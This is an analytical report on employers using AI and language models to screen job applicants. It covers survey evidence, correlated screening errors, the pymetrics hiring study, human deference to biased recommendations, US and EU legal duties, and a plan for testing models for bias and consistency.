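Surveys of AI in hiring rarely count language models separately from older software. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports a US Census Bureau survey in which 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when larger employers count for more. The survey received about 117,000 responses, but only around 10% of contacted firms replied, and the paper's main results don't include a figure for hiring.

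SHRM, a US association of human resources staff, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025, and 27% reported AI use in recruiting (*The State of AI in HR 2026*, SHRM, 2026). Some of that use is résumé parsing and interview scheduling, which need not involve judging anyone.

Companies that sell résumé services report much higher figures. In Resume Genius's 2026 survey of 1,500 US hiring managers, 87% used AI somewhere in recruitment and 58% used it to screen résumés. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026) puts AI use in hiring decisions at 73%. These companies have an interest in the subject, and they surveyed people who hire, some of whom may use a chatbot without a company policy. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites an even higher figure, that over 90% of US employers screen or rank applicants with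 algorithms, but it comes from a 2021 report, before ChatGPT was released.

The SHRM figure of about a quarter is probably the best guide to how common AI is in recruiting, but the share of employers that screen with language models is unknown.

### Human recruiters as the comparison

Human discrimination in hiring is well documented. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2004 study in which résumés with White names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black names. In Kline and colleagues' much larger experiment, employers contacted about 24% of applicants, and a distinctively Black name reduced the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, a little under a tenth. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) cites a study of a recruitment platform where recruiters sent 4% to 19% fewer messages to people from immigrant and minority backgrounds.

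This supports using a model only if the model is less biased than the recruiters it replaces. Wang and colleagues' models favoured Black candidates, so a model may have different biases rather than weaker ones. An employer who switches to a model may therefore change who loses out without making the process fair.

### Many separate errors or one shared error

It is usually good for a firm to judge applicants consistently. Language models are only partly consistent, because their choices can change with the order of candidates or the wording of a question. But even a perfectly consistent model can cause harm when many employers use it.

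Suppose a suitable applicant applies to five employers, each of which wrongly rejects 20% of suitable people. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject her is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%. If all five use the same screening tool, and it always gives the same answer for the same applicant, the chance is 20%. The table applies these two rates to 10,000 suitable applicants who each apply to all five employers.

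| Per 10,000 suitable applicants | Five independent screens | One shared screen |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections in total | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| People rejected by no employer | 3,277 | 8,000 |
| People rejected by all five | 3 | 2,000 |

Each employer makes as many mistakes as before, so none would notice a difference. The shared screen even helps most applicants, who now pass everywhere, but it concentrates all the rejections on 2,000 people, who can't escape the error by applying elsewhere.

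Real cases fall between these extremes. Suppose each employer uses a separate screen, but all of the screens wrongly reject 35% of one half of the applicants and 5% of the other half. The average is still 20%, but the chance of five rejections is ½ × (0.35⁵ + 0.05⁵), or 0.26%, about eight times as high as with independent errors. Human errors can overlap this way too. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) points out that hiring managers with the same social biases will mistakenly reject similar people, so the table's first column understates how often human recruiters all wrongly reject the same applicant.

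Employers who buy from different vendors may still get models that make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that language models are highly correlated even in their mistakes, and warns that this could systematically screen some applicants out of jobs. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) links correlated biases in language models to hiring that excludes some groups more often than others.

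### One vendor and 156 employers

Bommasani and colleagues studied 4.2 million real applications, which 3.4 million people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Every application went through software from one vendor, pymetrics.

The software judged applicants by how they played 12 or 16 online games, which measured traits such as planning and willingness to take risks. It was not a language model and did not read résumés. For each client, pymetrics trained a program to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The program gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as a recommendation.

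Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. None of these gaps was large enough to count as adverse impact, which means a substantially lower selection rate for one group. Analysing each position separately, the researchers found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions they could test and against Asian applicants in 5.3%. These positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black people and 14.7% of those from Asian people. If the software had recommended both groups for these positions as often as the most favoured group, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward.

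Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) explains how pooling can hide this with the example of a tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs but not for finance jobs. With invented numbers for 100 applicants from each group per job, it could look like this:

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70 | 50 |
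| Finance | 40 | 60 |
| Both | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 |

The totals are equal, yet each job has a large gap. The Bocconi team's near-zero average for women hid a similar pattern.

The study gives mixed evidence on whether employers can measure and correct a model's errors. A vendor can test for bias in good faith and miss it. Pymetrics tried to remove bias from each program before using it, but its own researchers had found no gap that would prompt scrutiny because they had pooled the positions. However, the software gave the same answer every time, so Bommasani and colleagues could run 939 past applicants through 495 of its programs to see what would have happened if they had applied more widely, which nobody could do with 495 recruiters. Employers still have to choose to check, and in SHRM's survey 56% did not formally measure the success of their AI investments.

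### Rejected everywhere

Bommasani and colleagues also counted how many people the software rejected for every position they applied to. This happened to 10% of those who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to ten. The software rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if its decisions were independent, these rates would be very roughly 3% (0.418⁴) and 0.02% (0.418¹⁰). The researchers calculated a more careful baseline from each position's own rejection rate, and the observed rate was higher than this baseline for every number of applications.

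A few employers used the same program. More often the programs differed but used the same information, because pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days. Someone who played badly one day could therefore be judged on those results by several employers.

However, a rate above the baseline doesn't prove that the software was wrong. Some applicants may have been a poor fit for most of these jobs, and accurate software would also have rejected them repeatedly. The researchers had no independent measure of how good the applicants were.

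They did find that rejections in Kline and colleagues' experiment closely matched the independent baseline, and suggest that the excess may be specific to centralised algorithms. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because Kline and colleagues wrote their fictitious résumés to be equally appealing, so there were no weak candidates for every employer to turn down. With real applicants, human recruiters might also all reject some of the same people.

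The least successful person in the simulation passed 52 of the 495 programs, but people usually apply to far fewer than 495 jobs. When the researchers simulated applications to jobs similar to those each person had chosen, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the programs had made their decisions independently.

The percentages can't be applied to language models, but each job still needs to be tested separately, and there is still a risk when related programs judge the same material. A résumé sent to five employers is the same text each time, much like a stored game result. Employers who use language models write their own prompts, which could make the decisions less alike, but this needs to be tested before anyone relies on it.

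### Does a shared screen leave more people without work?

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that employers who share a hiring algorithm don't leave more people without jobs. If 100 candidates apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the employers share an algorithm. An employer whose first choice has gone elsewhere hires the next candidate on the list, so someone rejected by one employer can still be hired by another.

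They illustrate this with two firms that each hire one of three candidates. If the firms share one ranking, there are six possible orders, and a given candidate comes last and gets no job in two of them. If they rank separately, there are 36 combinations, and the same candidate gets no job in 12, so the chance is one in three in both cases.

This is a good objection to the table of 10,000 applicants, which assumes that each employer takes everyone who passes. It is weaker when hiring is repeated. Suppose jobs last one season, and in each of three seasons two new firms hire one person each from the same three people. If all the firms share a ranking, the same person is left out every season. With fresh, independent rankings, the chance that the same person misses all three seasons is one in nine. Total unemployment is the same in both cases, but long unemployment is worse than a short spell,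 and Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that it makes future interviews less likely.

Hedden and Raghavan also note that bias may be easier to find and remove in one shared algorithm than in the combined effect of many. They accept that several different algorithms can make better choices than one of equal quality, because their errors partly cancel. An employer could get this benefit by combining several models into one, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether that is practical.

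### How far people follow a biased recommendation

The last premise is that a person will catch the model's mistakes. Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington tested this premise with 528 people recruited online in the United States, who made 1,526 usable decisions about 16 occupations. Half of the occupations were well paid, such as nurse practitioner, and the other half were poorly paid, such as housekeeper.

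For each decision, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified men, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The résumés signalled race through names and roles in organisations, such as treasurer of an Asian student union. The fifth candidate lacked the qualifications, and the researchers discarded decisions that included him, so each remaining decision had two candidates of one race and one of the other.

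Each participant first chose without AI, and then made three more choices with AI recommendations. The researchers simulated the recommendations instead of running a model live. Balanced recommendations named one candidate from each group. Moderately biased recommendations followed the racial preferences of the three embedding models from Wilson and Caliskan's audit, or reversed them. Severely biased ones named both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

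The table compares the percentage of recommendations that favoured White candidates with the estimated chance that a participant chose more White candidates than others.

| Recommendations | Well-paid jobs: AI | Well-paid jobs: people | Poorly paid jobs: AI | Poorly paid jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3 | – | 41.4 |
| Balanced | 50.0 | 48.8 | 50.0 | 53.7 |
| Moderately for White candidates | 73.7 | 75.0 | 76.5 | 70.4 |
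| Moderately for the others | 26.3 | 25.0 | 23.5 | 22.7 |
| Only White candidates | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 |
| Only the others | 0.0 | 9.3 | 0.0 | 13.8 |

When the AI's recommendations were moderately biased, people's choices did not differ significantly from them. When the bias was severe, people resisted a little but still followed the AI 85% to 91% of the time. The recommendations also influenced participants who called them poor. When the AI recommended only non-White candidates for well-paid jobs, these participants' chance of choosing mostly White candidates was still about 45 percentage points lower than without AI.

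People who considered the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only 4% on average when severe bias matched common racial stereotypes, but by 49% when it contradicted them. They may have recognised the familiar kind of bias and missed the other. The analysis was exploratory, so this result is a hypothesis for later studies rather than an established finding.

Before screening candidates, half the participants in the experiment took an implicit association test, which times how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. They were about 13% more likely than the others to choose candidates who went against the stereotype for the job. A University of Washington news article reports this as a 13% drop in bias, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests, because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The test affected which candidates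 people favoured for which jobs, but it is unclear whether it affected how closely they followed the AI.

The study shows that a reviewer is little protection in close decisions, where many of the biases in language models have the most effect. It doesn't show that people would accept a clearly worse candidate on a model's advice, because the four candidates were equally good and participants lost nothing by following the recommendation. Each participant also made only four decisions, so they had little chance to notice a pattern.

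### Recruiters in real workplaces

Results from Denmark are more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, from April 2023 to July 2025. Recruiters there can look at a list of candidates from a matching program before searching the CV database themselves. The lists from their own searches were fairer to men and women than the program's, and they were fairest when recruiters looked at the program's list before searching.

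The recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to look at the recommendations, so the vacancies where they looked may have differed from the rest in other ways. The program was also a matching model, not a chatbot. Still, Jobindex hid names, photos and gender, and the recruiters looked for more candidates instead of choosing from a closed list. These differences may explain why people helped here and not in Washington.

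Language models can also influence a decision before anyone reviews a recommendation. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 US recruiters between September and December 2025, all of whom had used generative AI for hiring. The recruiters believed they had the final say, but they also used AI to define job qualifications, write scoring guides for interviews and summarise what candidates had said. When a recruiter assesses a candidate using criteria and notes written by a model, the assessment is only partly independent of the model. Surati and colleagues also warn that recruiters, especially junior ones, may lose the skills they need to notice errors.

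The time needed to read rejected applications is another obstacle. The average pymetrics position had 2,404 applications, of which the software would reject about 1,005. Spending a minute on each of those would take nearly 17 hours. If reviewers read only the applications a model recommends, they can't correct its wrongful rejections.

### The case for deployment at its best

The best evidence for AI in hiring comes from interviews, where AI gathers information and people decide. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) randomly assigned applicants for customer service jobs to a human interviewer or an AI voice agent. Recruiters then evaluated the interviews and decided whom to hire. The main comparison covered 53,660 applications, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026).

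Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer than those interviewed by humans, 18% more likely to start the job, and 17% more likely to be working there after 30 days. The people hired were no less productive, and applicants interviewed by AI reported gender discrimination half as often. The AI interviews were also more consistent, and Jabarian and Henkel link this to their drawing out more useful information. This supports the premise about consistency, although the finding concerns asking questions, not judging the answers.

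In two field experiments reported in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, 2025), candidates shortlisted with the help of AI interview reports passed a final human interview more often than those shortlisted from résumés alone. The final interviewers did not know how each candidate had been shortlisted. The pass rate was 17.5 percentage points higher in one experiment (95% interval roughly 1 to 34) and 20 points higher in the other (roughly −3 to 43), so both estimates are imprecise. The gains were largest for junior candidates, whose résumés contain the least information. But 75% of those invited never completed the AI interview, so some of the burden of better screening fell on applicants.

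A defender of deployment can also accept that shared errors are dangerous but argue that making fewer errors overall is worth the risk. Suppose 10,000 suitable people each apply to the same five employers. If each employer's recruiters independently reject 20% of them, there would be 10,000 wrongful rejections, and about 3 people would be rejected by all five. If the employers instead shared a model that wrongly rejected only 5%, wrongful rejections would fall to 2,500, but 500 people would be rejected by all five. Most applicants would be better off, but a few hundred would be much worse off. No study has measured the error rates of both a language model and the recruiters it replaces, so it is unclear whether employers face this tradeoff or a worse one.

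Hedden and Raghavan describe a proposal by the philosopher Kathleen Creel that employers add some randomness to their screening, so that an applicant one model wrongly rejects is less likely to be shut out everywhere. For example, if five employers used the same model, each could pick 10% of its rejected applications at random and give them to a recruiter who doesn't know the model's decision. Someone the model wrongly rejects at all five would then have a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) that at least one recruiter reads her application. If the employers hired some of these people, they would also begin to learn how often the model is wrong about the applicants it rejects.

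## Legal duties and testing before use

An employer who screens applicants with a language model has to obey the same discrimination law as one who reads every CV. Some US states and cities, and the European Union, have added duties for automated tools, several of which take effect only in 2027. Nearly all of these rules concern differences between groups, or what an employer has to tell applicants. They deal much less with a model that changes its answer when the question or the order of candidates changes, so an employer who wants to detect this has to test for it.

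### Adverse impact and the four-fifths guideline

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law against job discrimination, forbids intentional discrimination and also covers practices that look neutral but have an adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group. An employer can defend such a practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. An applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would have served the same purpose with less impact.

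The usual yardstick for "substantially lower" comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / highest selection rate of any group

A ratio of selection rates below four-fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. If a model passes 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women, the selection rates are 30% and 21%, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.70. The women's rate would have to be at least 24% to meet the guideline.

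This is only a rule of thumb. If three of ten men and two of ten women pass, the ratio is 0.67, but the difference is one person. With 10,000 applicants of each sex, pass rates of 30% and 27% give a ratio of 0.90, which meets the guideline, although chance would almost never produce a gap that large. The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. A nine-point gap gives a ratio of 0.70 if the rates are 30% and 21%, but 0.90 if they are 90% and 81%.

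Some of the preferences in published audits would fail this test, since Title VII protects men as well as women. When Rozado gave models pairs of CVs, they chose the woman 56.9% of the time and the man 43.1%, a ratio of 0.76.

Title VII also restricts how employers can correct for bias. It forbids them to adjust employment test scores, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race or sex. A correction like the one Xian and colleagues designed, which can raise a score because the profile probably belongs to a woman, may therefore be unlawful in US hiring even if it makes selection rates more equal.

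### The federal retreat in 2026

The federal government is abandoning its own standard. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) that its guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The Justice Department said the guidelines "pressured employers to engage in racial discrimination". According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former agency leaders replied that the Supreme Court has for years treated the bans on intentional discrimination and on adverse impact as compatible.

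The EEOC plans to rescind the parts of the guidelines that interpret the law. Its agenda projected a final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but the National Law Review noted that no final rule had yet appeared.

Rescinding the guidelines would not repeal the statute. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that employers would still be liable for disparate impact, another name for adverse impact. The experts quoted in Maurer's *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (2026) advise employers to keep analysing their selection rates. An employer who stops may face less risk from the EEOC, but applicants can still sue.

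### New York, Colorado and California

New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest the US has to a compulsory bias test. Before using an automated hiring tool, an employer must have an independent audit less than a year old, publish a summary of it and notify candidates. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and by the two combined. If the tool gives scores, a group's "scoring rate" is the share of its members who score above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but a state audit in December 2025 criticised the city's enforcement.

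Colorado has moved away from testing. Its 2024 AI law required users of AI systems to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, but a federal court blocked enforcement in April 2026, before the law took effect, as Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, recounts. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* replaced it with a law that applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers hiring, lending and school admissions, among other fields, when a tool's output has more than a trivial influence on the decision. Employers and lenders will have to:

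- notify people that they use such a tool
- explain the tool's role within 30 days of an unfavourable decision
- offer a human review if that is commercially reasonable
- keep records for three years

The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, must look at the primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". This standard is demanding, given how closely people followed biased recommendations in Wilson and colleagues' experiment. The law exempts tools that only summarise information for a human reader, even though Nghiem and colleagues found that an evaluative sentence in a summary could make ratings vary with the applicant's name.

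Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce these duties, usually after giving the employer 60 days to fix the problem. In October, Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement had been suspended in connection with a suit the AI company xAI had brought against the old law. The attorney general has said he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise doesn't bind him.

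California's new privacy rules start on the same day but cover fewer tools. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they apply only to larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data, and only if the tool substantially replaces human decisions. The rules don't cover a tool if a recruiter understands its output, analyses it along with other relevant information and can change the decision. Where the rules apply, employers must let people opt out or appeal to a human. A hiring tool is exempt from that requirement if the employer uses it solely to assess ability to do the job, and it works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. An employer who relies on this exemption would be wise to have evidence that the tool works.

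Separate California rules, in force since October 2025, apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated tools. They make an employer's bias tests, or the lack of them, relevant evidence in a discrimination case, but they don't require employers to test.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading US lawsuit is about whether the company that supplies the software is also liable. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which supplies human resources software to more than 11,500 organisations. The plaintiffs allege that Workday's screening features discriminated against Black applicants, women, disabled people and people over 40. In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) provisionally let the age claims go forward as a group action, because Mobley had alleged a single policy of using Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants.

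Workday has since lost several rulings. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin held that California law could apply even to applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also let stand a claim that the software penalised "proxy indicators" of disability, such as gaps in employment, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). In July she refused to let the company appeal immediately against a ruling on the age claims.

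On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse the wider class actions the plaintiffs want. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that its customers make the decisions, that each customer switches on and configures the features itself, and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that the features scored them. Applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet found that the software discriminated.

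Workday's argument about customers' settings has some merit, because the same model can behave differently under another prompt or cut-off. But applicants see only the rejection, which makes it hard for them to prove a claim. Only the employer and the vendor can run the software again with one detail changed.

### The EU's AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, systems intended to filter job applications or evaluate candidates are high-risk, as are most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The developer must manage the system's risks, examine the training data for bias, document the system and design it for human oversight. The employer or lender must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and inform the people it judges. A lender must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. An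 employer who turns a general chatbot into a screening tool can take on the developer's duties too.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

### Do any of the rules require consistency?

A model can select men and women at equal rates and still treat individuals inconsistently. In BiasBuster, GPT-4 admitted 37.5% of students under one wording of the question and 78% under another. Suppose one staff member uses the first wording and a colleague uses the second, and each handles half the men and half the women. If the model treats the sexes alike, both have an admission rate of 57.75% and the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. Yet for at least 40% of the students, the outcome depends on which staff member handles the application.

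Order and earlier scores can also decide individual cases without producing adverse impact, as long as every group meets the unfavourable version equally often.

Of the laws described here, only the AI Act requires a test of consistency. Developers must test high-risk systems before release to ensure that they "perform consistently for their intended purpose". The Act doesn't say which changes to the prompt to try, so a developer could run the same prompt twice, never reverse the question, and conclude that the system is consistent. Local Law 144 requires only calculating group ratios, and Colorado's law requires no bias or consistency test.

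Consistency matters indirectly under Title VII, because an employer whose tool has an adverse impact must show that the tool is job-related. This is harder to show if a score depends partly on the applicant's place in the list. The Uniform Guidelines advise some employers to estimate how reliable a selection procedure is, but the EEOC plans to rescind those guidelines.

### A vendor compares its model with general ones

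Vendors tend to use the same measures as the rules. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compared nine general language models with Match Score, a model trained on hiring data. All four researchers worked for Eightfold, which owns Match Score, so they had an interest in the result.

The study used about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024, with names and other personal details removed. A candidate counted as successful after reaching a stage such as an on-site interview, an offer or a hire. The prompt told the general models not to judge anyone by race, gender or other protected traits. For a selection of the models, the table shows how well each ranked candidates (AUC) and its lowest impact ratio for any group.

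| Model | AUC | Gender | Race | Gender and race combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| o3-mini | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 v2 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.62 |

Match Score's better ranking is plausible, since methods trained on known outcomes also predict income better than language models without that training. But the outcomes in the Match Score comparison came from Eightfold's own audit data. If recruiters saw Match Score's ratings before deciding whom to interview, the ratings partly influenced the outcomes they were supposed to predict.

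The impact ratios are harder to interpret. Different groups may have applied for different jobs with different qualifications, so a low ratio doesn't prove that a model treated equal candidates unequally. GPT-4o's ratio of 0.77 compares Native American applicants with Asian applicants, and White applicants had a ratio of only 0.90. The margin of error for the 0.77 ratio runs from about 0.70 to 0.85, which includes the four-fifths threshold of 0.80. Using the lowest ratio among seven groups also exaggerates the disparity when some groups are small, though this also applied to Match Score, which still did much better.

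Anzenberg and colleagues conclude that employers should not use general models for hiring without extensive safeguards, while a purpose-built model can meet fairness rules "out of the box". The advice about general models is sound, but the claim about purpose-built models goes too far. The study pooled many kinds of job, and pooling is how pymetrics missed adverse impact in individual positions. The study also didn't test whether any model, including Match Score, gave consistent answers. The general models it tested are all old now, so a buyer should repeat the comparison with current models and the firm's own applicants.

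### A test plan

Before relying on a model, employers should test it for the biases described in earlier sections. They should use the exact prompt, settings and cut-off they will use in practice, because Karvonen and Marks found that adding a company's details to a neutral-looking prompt could bring out a bias.

| Test | Measure | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same prompt again | Share of decisions that change | Chance decides some cases |
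| Swap the order of candidates | Change in the stronger candidate's success rate | Place in the list affects who gets chosen |
| Reverse the question ("interview?" and "reject?") | Difference in pass rates, and share of decisions that change | The wording decides some cases |
| Remove the earlier score, then insert a low and a high one | Average change in the new score | The second assessment isn't independent |
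| Add and remove a clearly worse candidate | Change in each other candidate's chance of selection | The choice depends on who else applied |
| Compare scores with known local outcomes | Calibration error, overall and by group | The scores aren't usable as probabilities, and a fixed cut-off may be wrong |
| Vary names, affiliations and wording | Difference in pass rates or scores between groups | Identity cues affect the result |
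| Calculate selection rates for each job | Impact ratio, with its margin of error | Possible adverse impact, even if the model is consistent |

The first test provides the baseline for the others. Suppose an employer tries 200 applications and 4% of decisions change even though the prompt stays the same. Reversing the question then turns 20 rejections into passes and 18 passes into rejections. That changes 38 decisions, or 19%, far more than chance explains. The pass rate rises by only one percentage point, so an employer who looked only at that rate would conclude that the wording hardly matters.

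The number of applications tested limits what a good result can prove. If none of 200 decisions changes, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 1.5%. Applications close to the cut-off deserve extra attention because a small shift is most likely to change those decisions.

The identity test needs the most care. The employer should balance the cues across the applications, use lists of applicants with different qualifications, and decide beforehand how large a difference the test must be able to rule out.

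Calibration is the hardest property to test because it requires outcomes, which employers and lenders seldom have for the people they rejected. Until an employer has enough outcomes, it should use the scores only to rank applicants, if at all.

Cost is a weak reason to skip the remaining tests. Anzenberg and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o cost about $10.50 per 1,000 assessments in 2025. Running 200 applications ten times in each of two versions takes 4,000 assessments, or about $42 at that price. Staff time to prepare the versions and read the results will cost more.

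An employer should set the pass marks for these tests before seeing the results. It should not let a good result offset a bad one, because a model with equal selection rates can still fail a test for order effects, and a consistent model can penalise the same group every time. To show that the model picks good workers, the employer also needs evidence of how well the people it recommends do the job, which these tests don't measure.

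Test results can also become outdated, because a vendor can change a model without renaming the product, as happened with Bard, and a new line in a prompt can affect decisions as much as a new model. The employer should record the model version and prompt with every decision, and repeat the tests whenever either changes. From 2027, Colorado law makes it easier to know when to retest by requiring developers to notify customers of significant updates "within a reasonable time". The notice may come after the new version has rejected applicants, so the employer should ask for a contract that keeps the old version running until the tests are finished.
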